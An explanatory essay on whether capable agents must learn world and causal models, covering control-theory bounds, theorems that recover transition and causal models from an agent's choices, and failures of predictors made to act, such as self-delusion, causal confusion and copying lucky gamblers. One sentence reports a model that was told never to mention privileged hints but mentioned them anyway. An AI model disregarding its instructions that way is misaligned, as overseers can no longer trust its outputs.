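For each state of the device, an observer can now list the room's possible temperatures: 19 or 20 when the heater is on, and 20 or 21 when it is off. The observer may treat these lists as the thermostat's beliefs, and they change as a sensible person's beliefs would. Someone who knew the room was at 19 or 20 with the heater running would expect 20 or 21 a minute later. If the sensor then showed 21, she would be sure of 21. The thermostat's new "belief", 20 or 21, is vaguer than hers but consistent with it, which is acceptable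 because Virgo and colleagues allow an agent to forget.

An agent is a good regulator exactly when an observer can interpret it as having beliefs that update consistently and as always believing that its goal is satisfied. This theorem needs very few assumptions and doesn't require the agent to see the whole environment.

The theorem covers the doorstop too. A doorstop has only one state, so its "belief" is always the same list of possibilities, which no observation can shorten. Virgo and colleagues call this model trivial and contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs follow the case as clues rule out suspects. Most robots and animals fall somewhere between the two, but the theorem doesn't measure where a given system falls.

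It also relies on the observer to decide what the thermostat is for and to know that heaters warm rooms. The thermostat itself contributes one switch with two positions. This fits the information reading, but only for someone who already has a causal model of the room.

### What a sensor is worth

A different theorem does quantify what a controller must know. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, compared controllers that sense the system with controllers that act without sensing it, as a hand brake does. They measured knowledge by the *mutual information* I(X;C), the average number of bits by which learning the controller's state C reduces uncertainty about the system's initial state X. It is zero if X and C are independent.

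Let ΔH be the fall in the system's entropy from before the action to after it. Their bound is

ΔH(with sensing) ≤ ΔH(best without sensing) + I(X;C).

Each bit of information about the system therefore buys at most one extra bit of order.

The simplest case is a light that is equally likely to be on or off, so its entropy is 1 bit, and a controller that can either flip the switch or leave it alone. Without a sensor, the controller cannot reduce the entropy, because the light remains equally likely to be on or off whatever the controller does. A perfect sensor provides 1 bit of information. The controller can then flip the switch only when the light is on, so the light always ends up off and the entropy falls to 0.

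Touchette and Lloyd's *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems* (2004) works out what happens if the sensor makes mistakes. If it is wrong 10% of the time, the light ends up on 10% of the time, and the entropy that remains is

−0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.47 bits.

The controller has therefore removed about 0.53 bits. The sensor's reading provides about the same amount of information about the light, so the controller has used all of it.

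The proof treats a controller with a sensor as a set of blind controllers, one for each action. Knowing which of them is acting already reduces the uncertainty about the light by I(X;C) on average. That controller applies one fixed action, which can't remove more of the remaining uncertainty than the best blind action could. Adding the two amounts gives the bound.

Information can also be useless to a controller. Suppose the light is off 90% of the time to begin with, and the sensor is still wrong 10% of the time. The reading now provides about 0.21 bits of information. But when the sensor shows "on", the light is really on only half the time, so flipping it helps as often as it hurts, and the controller does just as well by ignoring the sensor.

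How much a controller has to sense depends on what it can do. If it had a button that always turned the light off, it could remove the whole bit of uncertainty about the light without sensing whether it was on. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* (2025) compares earplugs, which muffle sound without sensing it, with noise-cancelling headphones, which detect each incoming sound wave and play its opposite.

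Chaotic systems are at the other extreme, because small differences in them keep growing. If every available action doubles the range of states the system might be in, each step adds one bit of uncertainty, and the controller needs at least one new bit of information per step to keep that uncertainty from growing. For systems that run continuously, *Passive Entropy Rate Bounds the Information Required for Feedback Control* (2026) similarly ties the rate at which a controller must take in information to the rate at which entropy changes without control.

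In principle, then, an engineer could watch a machine reduce disorder and conclude that it must be sensing something. She would have to compare the reduction with the "best without sensing", which means the most disorder that a blind controller could remove from *any* starting distribution, including ones that never occur. *When bits of optimization imply bits of modeling* illustrates this with a game. A computer picks one of the 32 five-digit strings of zeros and ones at random, and a player enters a string of her own. If the two match, the computer outputs 00000. Otherwise it outputs the string it picked. The player wants the output to have as little entropy as possible.

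A player who guesses blindly lowers the entropy from 5 bits to about 4.94. A player who sees the first digit can lower it to 4.85, one who sees two digits to about 4.6, and one who sees all five to zero, by matching the computer every time. But if the computer picked only between 00000 and 11111, a player who always entered 11111 would remove a full bit without seeing anything. By this theorem, then, a player proves that she can see only if she removes more than 1 bit.

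The game also shows that a controller can have information without using it. A player who saw all five digits and entered the opposite of each would never match the computer, and the entropy would stay at 5 bits.

The bound requires a correlation between the light's state and the controller's action. Suppose an electrician wires the controller backwards, so that it flips the switch when the light is off. The light will now always end up on, but the mutual information is still 1 bit and the final entropy is still zero. To leave the light off rather than on, the controller also needs the facts about what each action does in each state, and entropy doesn't measure whether it has them.

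### Brooks's robots

None of this rules out controllers that are simple inside. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in *Intelligence without representation* that simple controllers are the right place to start. Many robots of the time built an internal description of the room, planned a route through it and then moved. These descriptions were hard to make and soon went out of date. Brooks held that the world is its own best model, because a robot can look to find out where a chair is.

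Rodney Brooks built his robots in layers, each connecting sensors to motors. The lowest layer of his robot Allen moved it away from anything its sonar detected, the next made it wander about, and a third sent it towards distant places. Allen had no central map. Like the fielder running to catch a ball, it reacted to whatever was in front of it at the time, so it could still cross a room with people walking about in it.

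Brooks thought intelligence in general could arise in this way, from loops of perception and action. Richens and colleagues think later work has largely supported him, because systems trained without an explicit model now handle a wide range of tasks. But evidence is growing that such systems develop their own models during training, and even plan with them. So must an agent that can do many things learn how its world works, even if its designers didn't intend it to?

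### Finding out what a robot knows by offering it a choice

Richens and colleagues answer yes, for agents that can follow a wide range of goals. Their environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which one it is in. Each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, which form the transition model. The agent can eventually reach every state from any other.

A simple goal is to be in a certain state or take a certain action, either now, at the next step, or eventually. Simple goals can form a sequence, as in "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher". Two or more sequences can form an either-or goal, which the agent achieves by completing any one of them. In one example from the paper, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine or find an engineer and report the fault. The *depth* n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

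The agent is a policy that chooses an action based on its goal and everything that has happened so far. For every goal up to depth n, its chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is the regret, a measure of how much worse the agent does than the best possible policy. If δ is 0.1 and the best policy would succeed 80% of the time, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The definition does not specify how the agent was trained or what is inside it.

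The proof is a way to find out the transition model by watching what the agent chooses. Suppose a delivery robot works in a building with a sticky door that opens on 70% of pushes. An inspector who doesn't know this figure gives the robot an either-or goal:

- flash a green light, then push the door on 25 separate occasions and have it open *at most* k times;
- or flash a red light, then push the door on 25 separate occasions and have it open *more than* k times.

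The robot must flash one of two lights before it touches the door, and it is bound by that choice. Since it can always get back to the door eventually, its chances depend only on how often the door opens. The inspector notes the colour and asks again with a different k.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Light a perfect robot flashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 32% | 68% | red |
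| 17 | 49% | 51% | red |
| 18 | 66% | 34% | green |

A perfect robot switches from red to green at k = 18. The change came somewhere between 17 and 18, so the inspector takes the midpoint, 17.5, and divides it by the number of pushes, 25. This gives 0.7, which is correct, and the inspector got it without opening up the robot or even watching it push the door.

With an imperfect robot, the inspector's estimate is slightly less precise. At δ = 0.2, the robot may choose the less likely option if that option is at least 80% as likely as the other. In the table, this allows it to choose green at k = 17, where the chances are nearly equal, but not at k = 16. If it does, the inspector would estimate 0.66 instead of 0.70.

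By repeating this for every state, action and outcome, the inspector recovers the whole transition model. If P is the true probability and P̂ the estimate, then

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

Each push adds two steps to the goal, one for reaching and pushing the door and one for what the door does. The light adds one more, so 25 pushes make a goal of depth n = 51. If the door opens half the time (P = 0.5) and the robot is perfect (δ = 0), the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1, so the estimate will lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

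The formula also implies that even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it maintains its success rate over long sequences. A robot that succeeds only half as often as it could (δ = 0.5) has an error bound of 0.14 at the same depth. If it does equally well on goals of depth 501, the bound falls to about 0.04.

Rare events are an exception. If a door opens on 1% of pushes, the error bound at depth 51 is 0.02, twice the probability, so a good robot might be badly wrong about how often the door opens.

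Planning produces a policy from a model and a goal, while inverse reinforcement learning infers the goal from a model and a policy. In this procedure, the inspector infers the remaining element, the model, from the policy and the goals.

The transition model she recovers is a specific kind of causal knowledge. It gives the probability of each next state if the robot were made to push, because the robot sees everything that affects what happens next, so no hidden confounder can influence both its action and the result. Unlike the earlier delivery robot's table of values, a transition model can be used for any goal. But it covers only the effects of the agent's own actions, and an agent that must cope with changes in the environment itself needs to know more.

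### Testing the procedure

Richens and colleagues tried this on a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions, where each action in a given state had at most five possible results. They trained agents on 500 to 10,000 steps of random actions, with ten agents for each amount of training, and then queried the agents with goals of depth 10 to 600.

They used a simpler set of choices, between n successes in a row and k failures in a row. A door that opens 70% of the time is about as likely to open ten times in a row (2.8%) as to stay shut three times in a row (2.7%), so, as before, the point at which an agent switches from one choice to the other reveals the probability.

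For agents trained on 500 steps, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.17 at depth 10 and still 0.155 at depth 600. For agents trained on 10,000 steps, it was 0.066 at depth 10 and 0.031 at depth 600. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee covered none of them, but the procedure still worked well as long as their average performance was good.

The agents in this test were built to learn a transition model from their wandering and plan with it. The procedure used only their choices, so the experiment is good evidence that choices can reveal a model the agent has. It doesn't show whether agents trained without a model come to have one. The argument that they do rests on the theorem.

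### Agents that look one step ahead

The bound is uninformative at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues proved a companion theorem that explains why. If an agent pursues only goals that it must achieve with its next step, its choices put no limits on what any of the transition probabilities could be, even if it chooses perfectly every time.

Suppose the robot can push or pull the door, and its only goal is for the door to be open a moment later. If it chooses to push, that choice is consistent with success rates of 90% for pushing and 10% for pulling, with 51% and 49%, or even with 3% for both, if the robot has to do something. An agent like this needs to know only which action is best for each outcome, just as an advertiser needs to know only which customers an ad would sway most, so it need not contain a transition model. Its policy does show that pushing works at least as well as pulling,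 which is a small piece of causal information.

Longer goals are different because the agent must compare unlike options, such as opening one door twelve times and walking to find an engineer. It can't do that well if it knows only which action is better at each step.

This narrows the disagreement with Brooks. A robot like Allen takes no instructions and has only a few fixed behaviors, so the theorem doesn't apply to it, and Brooks was right that it can work without a model. He was also right that engineers needn't build a model in. But if Richens and colleagues' assumptions hold, no engineer can produce an agent that handles long and varied goals without learning how the world responds to its actions. Training such an agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model, because anyone who had the agent could extract such a model from it.

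Richens and colleagues say they have proved that a model exists in the policy, but not that the agent uses it to plan or knows anything in a deeper sense. Suppose an enormous table lists the right action for every goal and every history. The inspector could query it about the door and get 0.7, although the table contains no probabilities and only looks up answers. The theorem therefore supports the information reading of "require", in a much richer version than the thermostat did, but does not settle the representation reading.

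The other limit they mention is that their agent sees the whole state of its environment. The fisherman doesn't see the air pressure, and a robot doesn't see what is behind the door. It is not yet clear what an agent would have to learn about hidden things to be equally flexible.

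## Does coping with changed conditions require a causal model?

The delivery robot with the sticky door could pursue almost any goal, but its building never changed. If someone oiled the door or cut the power to one wing, a robot that knew only the old building might choose badly. Researchers call such a change in how the environment produces its data a *distribution shift*, and old correlations may fail after one. Richens and Everitt asked what an agent must know to keep choosing well after such shifts without practising in the new conditions.

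One of their examples is a doctor who sorts patients by risk and moves to a ward where everyone has already had a certain treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, so a symptom that was a good warning sign on the old ward may be a poor one on the new ward. The doctor knows about the treatment but can't experiment by making random decisions about patients, so he has to rely on what he already knows.

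### An agent that hears what has changed

In Richens and Everitt's set-up, the agent makes one decision and gets a payoff, or *utility*, that depends on the decision and on some variables in the world. The agent may see some of the variables but not others. Somebody changes the world and tells the agent exactly what changed, and the agent chooses a policy for the changed world. Its *regret* is the average payoff it loses compared with the best policy for that world.

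Telling the agent about the change makes its task easier, which strengthens the result. An agent that could cope without being told could also cope when told, by ignoring the information. The harder task therefore requires any knowledge that the easier one does.

The changes are *local interventions*, which replace a variable's value using a rule that depends on no other variable. Examples are forcing a lamp off, adding two degrees to every temperature, and swapping yes and no. "Make the lamp copy the thermometer" isn't local. If the thermometer already depended on the lamp, that change would create a circle, so deciding whether to allow it would require knowing the causal graph in advance, which is what the proof is supposed to recover. The agent must also cope with *mixtures*, such as "force the lamp off with probability 0.3, otherwise leave it alone", and with losing access to variables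 it normally observes.

The first of Richens and Everitt's two main assumptions is that the decision doesn't change any part of the world that matters to the payoff. Taking an umbrella is one such decision. In an unchanging world, a forecast is enough for these decisions, so the theorems cover a case where causal knowledge seemed least necessary.

The second assumption is that the best policy depends on how the world behaves. This rules out cases like the fisherman who keeps his boat safe by staying in harbour every day.

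### Finding the causes behind a bet

Suppose a locked room contains two lamps, X and Y. An agent outside can't see them but knows how they behave. It bets on whether a lamp is on, and wins 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. An inspector knows nothing about the lamps, but she can announce changes and watch how the agent bets.

Lamp X is on with some probability p. The agent bets that it is on, so p must be at least one half. The inspector now announces that, with probability q, somebody will force X off. The lamp will then be on with probability (1 − q)p, so the best bet flips when

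(1 − q)p = 1/2.

She raises q a little at a time, and the agent switches its bet at q = 0.375. So p = 0.5 / (1 − 0.375) = 0.8. If the agent had bet "off" at the start, she would have announced a chance of forcing the lamp on instead.

She can find the direction of an arrow in a similar way. Suppose both lamps are on 72% of the time, both are off 12% of the time, only X is on 8% of the time, and only Y is on 8% of the time. These figures stay the same if the lamps trade names, so they give no clue about which lamp influences the other. Y is on 90% of the time when X is on, and 40% of the time when X is off. The inspector asks for bets on Y while somebody forces X on or off:

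| What happens to X | Chance that Y is on, if X influences Y | Chance that Y is on, if Y influences X |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 80% | 80% |
| Somebody forces it on | 90% | 80% |
| Somebody forces it off | 40% | 80% |

When X is forced off, the agent bets "off" if X influences Y and "on" if Y influences X, so the inspector can distinguish the two cases from a single bet. To find the exact probabilities, she adds a chance q of forcing Y off, as she did with X. With X forced on, the agent switches its bet at q = 0.444 if X influences Y, and at q = 0.375 if it doesn't.

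The last column would be the same if a hidden third factor controlled both lamps. To check for one, she would need bets on X made while somebody forces Y. The theorems require the list of variables to include every common cause.

The inspector can even learn about a variable that the agent never bets on. Suppose X influences Y and the agent bets only on Y. The inspector knows that Y is on 90% of the time with X forced on, 40% of the time with X forced off, and 80% of the time with X left alone. If p is the probability that X is on when left alone, then 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.8, so p is again 0.8.

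Richens and Everitt's general proof works backwards from the payoff to its direct causes, and then to the causes of those. For each variable, they fix all the others, then change them one at a time. If changing one of them changes the variable's probabilities, there is an arrow from that one to the variable.

### Three theorems and a simulation

The first theorem shows that if we know a perfect agent's policy for every mixture of local interventions, we can work out the causal graph and the probabilities of all the variables that influence the payoff. This includes causal relations among hidden variables, even though the agent makes only one kind of decision and has one payoff.

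The theorem holds for almost all decision problems, and the exceptions require an exact coincidence. For example, a variable might change how widely a payoff varies but leave its average the same. It would then never affect the best decision, so no choice could reveal it. By contrast, the causal hierarchy theorem implies that data from passive observation almost never determine the effects of every intervention.

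The second theorem covers agents that make mistakes. If the agent's regret never exceeds δ, one can recover an approximate model, with errors that grow in proportion to δ when δ is small. Suppose the betting agent may lose up to 0.05 per bet on average. It can make the worse bet whenever the two chances of winning differ by 5 percentage points or less. It might therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.344 and q = 0.406, and the inspector's estimate of p could be anywhere from 0.76 to 0.84. The procedure doesn't add false arrows, but it can miss weak ones. If forcing X changed Y's chance of being on only from 80% to 81%, she couldn't detect the effect and would leave out the arrow from X to Y.

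The third theorem is the converse. Somebody with the causal model can calculate the best policy for any change, and for any payoff that depends on the same variables. A slightly inaccurate model gives slightly worse policies. Together, the theorems mean that a highly adaptable policy contains the same information as an approximate causal model.

Suppose a learner has only records of the two lamps and is told that somebody has forced X off. Betting that Y is on wins 80% of the time if Y influences X, but only 40% if X influences Y. Betting that Y is off wins 20% of the time in the first case and 60% in the second. Since the records are the same in both cases, no learning method can guarantee the best bet. Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem hidden inside the problem of adapting. Observations from a changed room could help, because if somebody alters Y and X then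 comes on less often, Y must influence X.

They also tested the recovery procedure on 1,000 randomly generated environments. Each had a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, with an arrow between them in a random direction. When the simulated agents could lose up to 30% of the original difference in payoff between the two decisions, the procedure found the right graph about 90% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. But the researchers calculated the agents' choices from the true environment, so the experiment tests how well one can extract a model from imperfect choices, not whether ordinary training produces an agent that has one.

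### When the decision changes the world

Most actions do change the world. A robot in a factory moves tools around and turns materials into products. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved that agents that adapt to distribution shifts must have learned a causal model in such settings too. ("Mediation" means that the action affects the payoff through something else in the environment.)

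A workshop paper by the same researchers, *Causal Discovery via Adaptive Agents in Multi-Agent and Sequential Decision Tasks* (2025), gives the example of an AI system that controls a lawn sprinkler. The system knows the month, which affects the chance of rain, and both rain and the sprinkler make the grass wet. It is rewarded for wet grass but penalized for using the sprinkler. As with the lamps, an inspector can announce changes and find the points where the system's best decision switches.

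In this version, however, the inspector must also know at the start which variables the decision directly affects, what else affects them, and with what probabilities. For the lawn, she must know how rain and the sprinkler wet the grass. She can then recover how the month affects rain. The workshop proof therefore assumes the direct effects of the agent's own action rather than extracting them. It also assumes a perfect agent.

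The requirement is weaker for tasks that unfold over time. In these tasks, the inspector needs to know in advance only the effects that occur at the same step as the action, and she can work out the effects on the next step. But conditions must stay the same from step to step. Ceriscioli and Mohan imagine a farm in the rainy season, when the soil is already soaked. An inspector who studied only two consecutive days in that season would conclude that irrigation has no effect on soil moisture.

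### When nobody says what has changed

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that have to discover the change for themselves. The agent sees its present state, knows its goal and may remember what has happened so far. The payoff rule stays the same across environments, but the effects of the agent's actions may differ.

The test environment is a corridor leading to a fork, with one arm going up and the other down. The agent is given the end it has to reach. In some runs the controls are swapped, so that pressing "up" moves it down. The fork looks the same whether or not the controls are swapped, even though the correct button differs.

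Their first theorem shows that a nearly perfect agent must remember something that distinguishes these cases. If its memory at the fork were the same in both cases, it would press each button equally often in both, even though the correct button differs. Suppose the agent always reaches the fork, the correct turn is worth 1 more than the wrong one, and its average loss is at most 0.1 in each case. It then presses the correct button at least 90% of the time in each case. So somebody who knew its goal and could read its memory could tell, at least 90% of the time, whether the controls were swapped.

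The researchers trained several kinds of neural network, each eight times. A network with no memory succeeded in 19% of runs, although committing to either arm would have succeeded in 50%. It often stalled at the fork or went back along the corridor until time ran out. A network given its last few positions and actions reached 88%, and two *recurrent* networks, which carry information forward from step to step, reached 75% and 78%. A network with no memory but with a label saying whether the controls were swapped succeeded every time. A recurrent network with the same label reached only 78%, so some of the failures probably came from difficulty in training rather than missing information.

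Yamin and colleagues then tried to tell from each network's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the agent's first visit to the fork, they did no better than chance, because nothing in the corridor gives a clue. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, they were right 97% to 100% of the time for the networks with memory, but still only 50% of the time for the one without.

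This is evidence about something inside an agent, so it supports the representation reading of "require" more directly than the betting theorems do. But the memory needs to hold only one fact, whether the controls are swapped, and the rest of what the agent knows can stay in its fixed policy. A second theorem shows that if the memory is also good enough to predict how well each action would do on a range of one-step test goals, one can decode from it the likely result of each action at that point. In the experiment, decoding from one recurrent network's memory cut the error in predicting the next position at the fork from 46% to 17%, while decoding from the network without memory didn't reduce it.

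An agent that already has a causal model can handle this uncertainty by planning. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) describes an agent that assigns probabilities to the possible current states and to the changes that may have occurred. At the fork, it might start by treating the two sets of controls as equally likely. If it pressed "up" and moved down, it would know the controls were swapped and could plan the rest of the route with that in mind.

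### Why new environments take more knowledge than new goals

An agent that can pursue long and varied goals must have learned a transition model. Richens and colleagues point out that coping with new environments takes strictly more knowledge, because a transition model can leave open which of two causally linked variables affects the other when both change in the same step.

In the lamp example, suppose a robot can press a red or a blue button. After red, both lamps are on 72% of the time, both are off 12% of the time, and each is on alone 8% of the time, as before. After blue, Y is on 60% of the time, whether or not X is on. The transition model gives the probability of each combination after each button. The robot can use these probabilities to plan for any goal, such as lighting Y or lighting both lamps. To light Y, it should press red, which works 80% of the time.

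Now somebody unplugs X. If X influences Y, red will light Y only 40% of the time, and the robot should switch to blue. If Y influences X, red will still work 80% of the time. The transition model for the original room is the same in both cases, so a robot that handled every goal there perfectly could still press the wrong button once X is unplugged.

The problem would disappear if the robot recorded the room often enough to see how one lamp's state affected the other's a moment later. The transition model would then include the causal arrow between the lamps, provided no hidden variable was involved. So the problem depends partly on how short the model's time steps are.

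Some causal questions also can't be answered with any transition model. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves a result like the one for goal-following robots, but for agents that do well on average over a set of test goals, even if they fail badly at a few. The model recovered from such an agent gives the effects of actions but not *counterfactuals*, meaning what would have happened on a particular occasion if the agent had acted differently.

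For example, suppose a door opens on half of all pushes and half of all pulls. It might jam half the time, so that neither works, or its latch might reset at random after each attempt, so that exactly one works. The transition probabilities are the same in both cases, but when a push fails, pulling instead would also have failed in the first case and would have succeeded in the second.

### How wide the range of changes has to be

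The theorems for changed environments assume an agent that meets an extremely high standard. A yes-or-no variable allows four local changes: leaving it alone, swapping its values, forcing it to yes, or forcing it to no. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, not counting mixtures of them. Richens and Everitt's agent must do well under all of them, including changes to variables it never sees. No real doctor faces a test like that, and many of the changes would be physically impossible.

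Coping with a narrower range of changes can require much less causal knowledge. Suppose the only thing that changes for the fisherman is how often low pressure comes, and his barometer always works. Storms still come on 80% of low-pressure days, so his old statistics are enough to justify staying in harbour when the reading is low. If somebody might also glue the needle, he has to know that a glued needle is no evidence about the weather, and if somebody might change the air pressure, he has to know how pressure affects storms.

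Richens and Everitt expect an agent that copes with fewer changes to still reveal some causal knowledge, though less than a full model. They don't prove how much it would reveal.

Feedback can also replace knowledge. The fielder copes with different winds and speeds by continuing to watch the ball, so he doesn't have to learn how the wind affects its path. He would fail if he ran with his eyes shut, and the theorems assume an agent that can also cope with something like that, the loss of its usual observations.

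Experience with machine learning also suggests that ordinary statistical training can cope well with changed conditions. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) discuss studies in which models trained only to minimise their average error matched or beat methods designed for distribution shifts. These models also did better when they used all the available information rather than only the causes of the outcome. Reddy and colleagues attribute this to changes in hidden confounders. They prove that when hidden confounders change, good predictions require learning relationships specific to each environment as well as those that hold everywhere.

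These findings count against the advice to rely only on causes, but they don't contradict the theorems. A fisherman who threw away his barometer because it doesn't cause storms would be worse at predicting them. With a causal model, he can work out when to trust its readings. The benchmarks also cover only a limited set of changes, so a method can do well on them without meeting the theorems' standard.

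### What "informationally equivalent" leaves open

Even an agent that meets that standard might only look up its answers, as the goal-following robot might. In the lamp example, it could store a list of the points at which to change its bet, such as 0.375 when nobody touches X and 0.444 when somebody forces X on. The list contains no arrows and no probabilities of a lamp being on, but an inspector could calculate both from it. So these theorems, too, support only the information reading of "require".

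The inspector also supplies part of the model herself, since she chooses the variables and knows how the payoff depends on them. She might describe a ward in terms of diseases and symptoms, while the doctor thinks mainly in terms of types of patient he has seen before. His decisions could fit her causal graph even if he doesn't think in terms of her variables.

Limited storage gives some reason to expect an agent to learn more than a list of policies. A causal model of ten yes-or-no variables, each with at most two direct causes, needs no more than 40 probabilities. A list with a separate entry for every combination of local changes would need more than a million rows, which the agent would have to fill in during training. An agent with limited memory and experience would do better to store the 40 probabilities and work out its policy when it needs one. However, this argument is about efficiency,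 and the theorems place no limit on storage.

To get evidence that an agent has such a representation, researchers have to look inside it. Richens and Everitt cite a 2022 study by Kenneth Li and colleagues of a neural network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. The network had developed an internal representation of the board. When the researchers altered that representation, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions unlike any in its training. This is good evidence that the network used the representation, although the researchers found a representation of the board's state rather than a graph of causes.

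## What goes wrong when a system trained to predict is made to act?

The Othello network only had to predict moves, but one could turn it into a player by having it make the moves it predicts. Language models became agents in much this way. They learn to predict the next word of human-written text, and a program that sends out the predicted word or runs the predicted command is acting. Between 2019 and 2022, researchers showed that such a system can act badly even if its predictions are excellent.

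### Two doors

*Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains one of these failures with a game about two boxes. A prize is in the left box half the time and in the right box otherwise. An expert who knows where it is always opens the correct box. A model is trained on thousands of rounds but never gets the prize's location before the expert chooses. It learns that the expert opens each box half the time, and that the opened box always contains the prize.

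As predictions about the expert, these can't be improved. But now the model has to play. It imitates the expert by opening each door half the time, which amounts to tossing a coin, and this time it picks left. In its records, everyone who picked left found the prize there, so it predicts the prize with certainty. The true chance is one half:

P(prize | left) = 1, but P(prize | do(left)) = 1/2.

The location of the prize is a confounder because it determined both the expert's choice and what was behind the door. The location doesn't influence the model's choice, so that choice is no evidence of where the prize is, just as a barometer needle is no evidence about the weather when the fisherman pushes it. Ortega and colleagues use the term *self-delusion* for the mistake of treating the model's own choice as evidence.

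Their remedy is to treat the model's own actions as interventions. Let θ be the hidden fact, a the action and o the result. After watching an expert, the probability of θ should be proportional to

P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a).

The middle factor is the chance that the expert would choose a if θ were true. If the model chose a without knowing θ, the calculation must leave that factor out. The probability that the prize is on the left then stays at one half until the door opens. The model can still learn from the results of its actions, but not from the fact that it took them.

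With two doors the mistake does little harm, since the model soon sees what is behind the door. It does more harm when the results are uncertain and the choices repeat. *Shaking the foundations* gives an example with five slot machines, where one pays out on 75% of plays and each of the others on 25%. The expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time. If the model starts with no idea which machine is best, plays machine 3 and wins nothing, the probability that machine 3 is best should fall from 20% to 8%. If the model also counts its own choice as an expert's, the probability rises to 33% instead. Each play of machine 3 multiplies its odds against any other machine by six, and a loss only divides them by three, so the model can grow more confident in machine 3 while it keeps losing.

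Ortega and colleagues simulated six runs of 20 plays each, three with this mistake and three without it. In one run with the mistake, the model played the same poor machine 19 times, though that machine paid out only 5 times. In another, it settled on a different poor machine, and in the third it found the best one. In all three corrected runs, the model found the best machine and chose it in at least eight of the last ten plays.

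A language model faces the same problem because it predicts each word from text that includes the words it has already produced. If it treats its own guess as the words of someone who knew the answer, it uses the guess as evidence. Ortega and colleagues imagine a restaurant chatbot that guesses there are cheeseburgers on the menu. The customer corrects it twice. Each time, it agrees that the menu has tacos, then goes back to cheeseburgers when the customer asks again.

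### When the distinction makes no difference

A model that can see where the prize is before it chooses can safely imitate the expert, because it has nothing left to infer from its own choice. A good clue is nearly as useful. Suppose a note on the wall names the correct door 99% of the time. A model that follows the note and then treats its own choice as an expert's will be certain that the prize is behind that door when it should be 99% sure, but this error hardly matters. Ortega and colleagues think many practical tasks are like this.

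*A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) extends the condition from the kidney-stone example to transition models. If a hidden confounder remains, the probability of the next state given an action is only a prediction, not the effect of taking that action.

More records of the expert wouldn't help the model with the doors, because none of them would show anyone opening the wrong one. Having an expert present during training does help. The model opens a door and sees what is behind it, and the expert then reveals which door was right. Half of the model's choices now fail, so it learns that its own choices aren't evidence about the prize.

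Recordings can't replace the expert here. If the model opens the right-hand door in a round where the recorded expert opened the left, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The model can't use another recording that begins with the right-hand door instead, because the prize was on the right in that round. In 2021, Ortega and colleagues considered this an open problem.

Language models are still sometimes trained to imitate an expert that has information they lack. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), researchers gave a model hints from earlier successful attempts and told it never to mention them, but it did anyway. A second model trained to imitate this text without the hints might well learn to write as though it had them.

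### Braking because the brake light is on

An imitator can also fail when it sees everything the expert saw. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives an example in which two identical neural networks learn to drive from recordings of a human driver. One sees the road and the dashboard, where a light comes on whenever the driver brakes. The other sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both predict the driver's actions well, but only the second drives well, because the first has learned to brake when the light is on.

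An invented example shows why the recordings don't reveal this problem. Suppose they cover 1,000 moments and include five stops, and the light shows whether the driver was braking a moment earlier. The rule "brake if the light is on" is wrong only at the first moment of each stop and the first moment after it, so it predicts 990 of the 1,000 moments correctly. But when the network drives, the light is off at the start, so the network doesn't brake and the light never comes on. The network therefore never brakes, even for a pedestrian.

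The network with more information drives worse, and de Haan and colleagues regard this as the telltale symptom of the problem. They reprint results from an earlier study of driving in a realistic video game. Networks that were given the car's recent path predicted the human driver's actions better than networks that weren't, but drove only about half as far and had nearly twice as many collisions (6.5 against 3.4 on average, though with a wide spread).

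To fix this, de Haan and colleagues trained a single network while blanking out random subsets of its inputs, so that it learned a separate policy for each guess about which inputs matter. With ten inputs, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 guesses. They then either let the network act on different guesses and kept those that earned the most reward, or asked the expert what to do in situations where the policies disagreed most. The second method needed far fewer questions than DAgger, the standard method in which an expert corrects a learner in situations the learner reaches by its own actions. Both methods choose among the guesses using information from outside the original recordings.

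Knowing in advance which clue will mislead the learner avoids some of this effort. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) focuses on the most common misleading clue, the expert's previous action, and its method needs no access to the environment during training. The problem persists in robotics. *CIVIL* (2025) gives the example of a robot learning to pick up a coffee cup. If the cup always stands next to a bowl, the robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses recordings of where the human demonstrator was looking to guide the learner towards the relevant clues.

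### Copying lucky gamblers

A third kind of predictor learns from records of both good and bad results. A *Decision Transformer*, for example, learns to predict which action people took in a situation when they ended up with a certain total reward. To use it, someone specifies a high reward, and the system takes the action it predicts.

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, showed how this fails when results depend on chance. In a simple version of their example, one action always pays 1. Another is a gamble that pays 1 half the time but loses so much otherwise that it averages −2.5. Suppose the records contain 100 cases of each. The reward was 1 in all 100 safe cases and in 50 of the gambles, so a third of the people who earned 1 had gambled. A system that aims for a reward of 1 will therefore gamble a third of the time, and its average reward will be

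(2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−2.5) ≈ −0.17.

The system could have had 1 every time. By selecting the good results, it drops every losing gamble from the evidence, so more data would only confirm that a third of these winners were gamblers.

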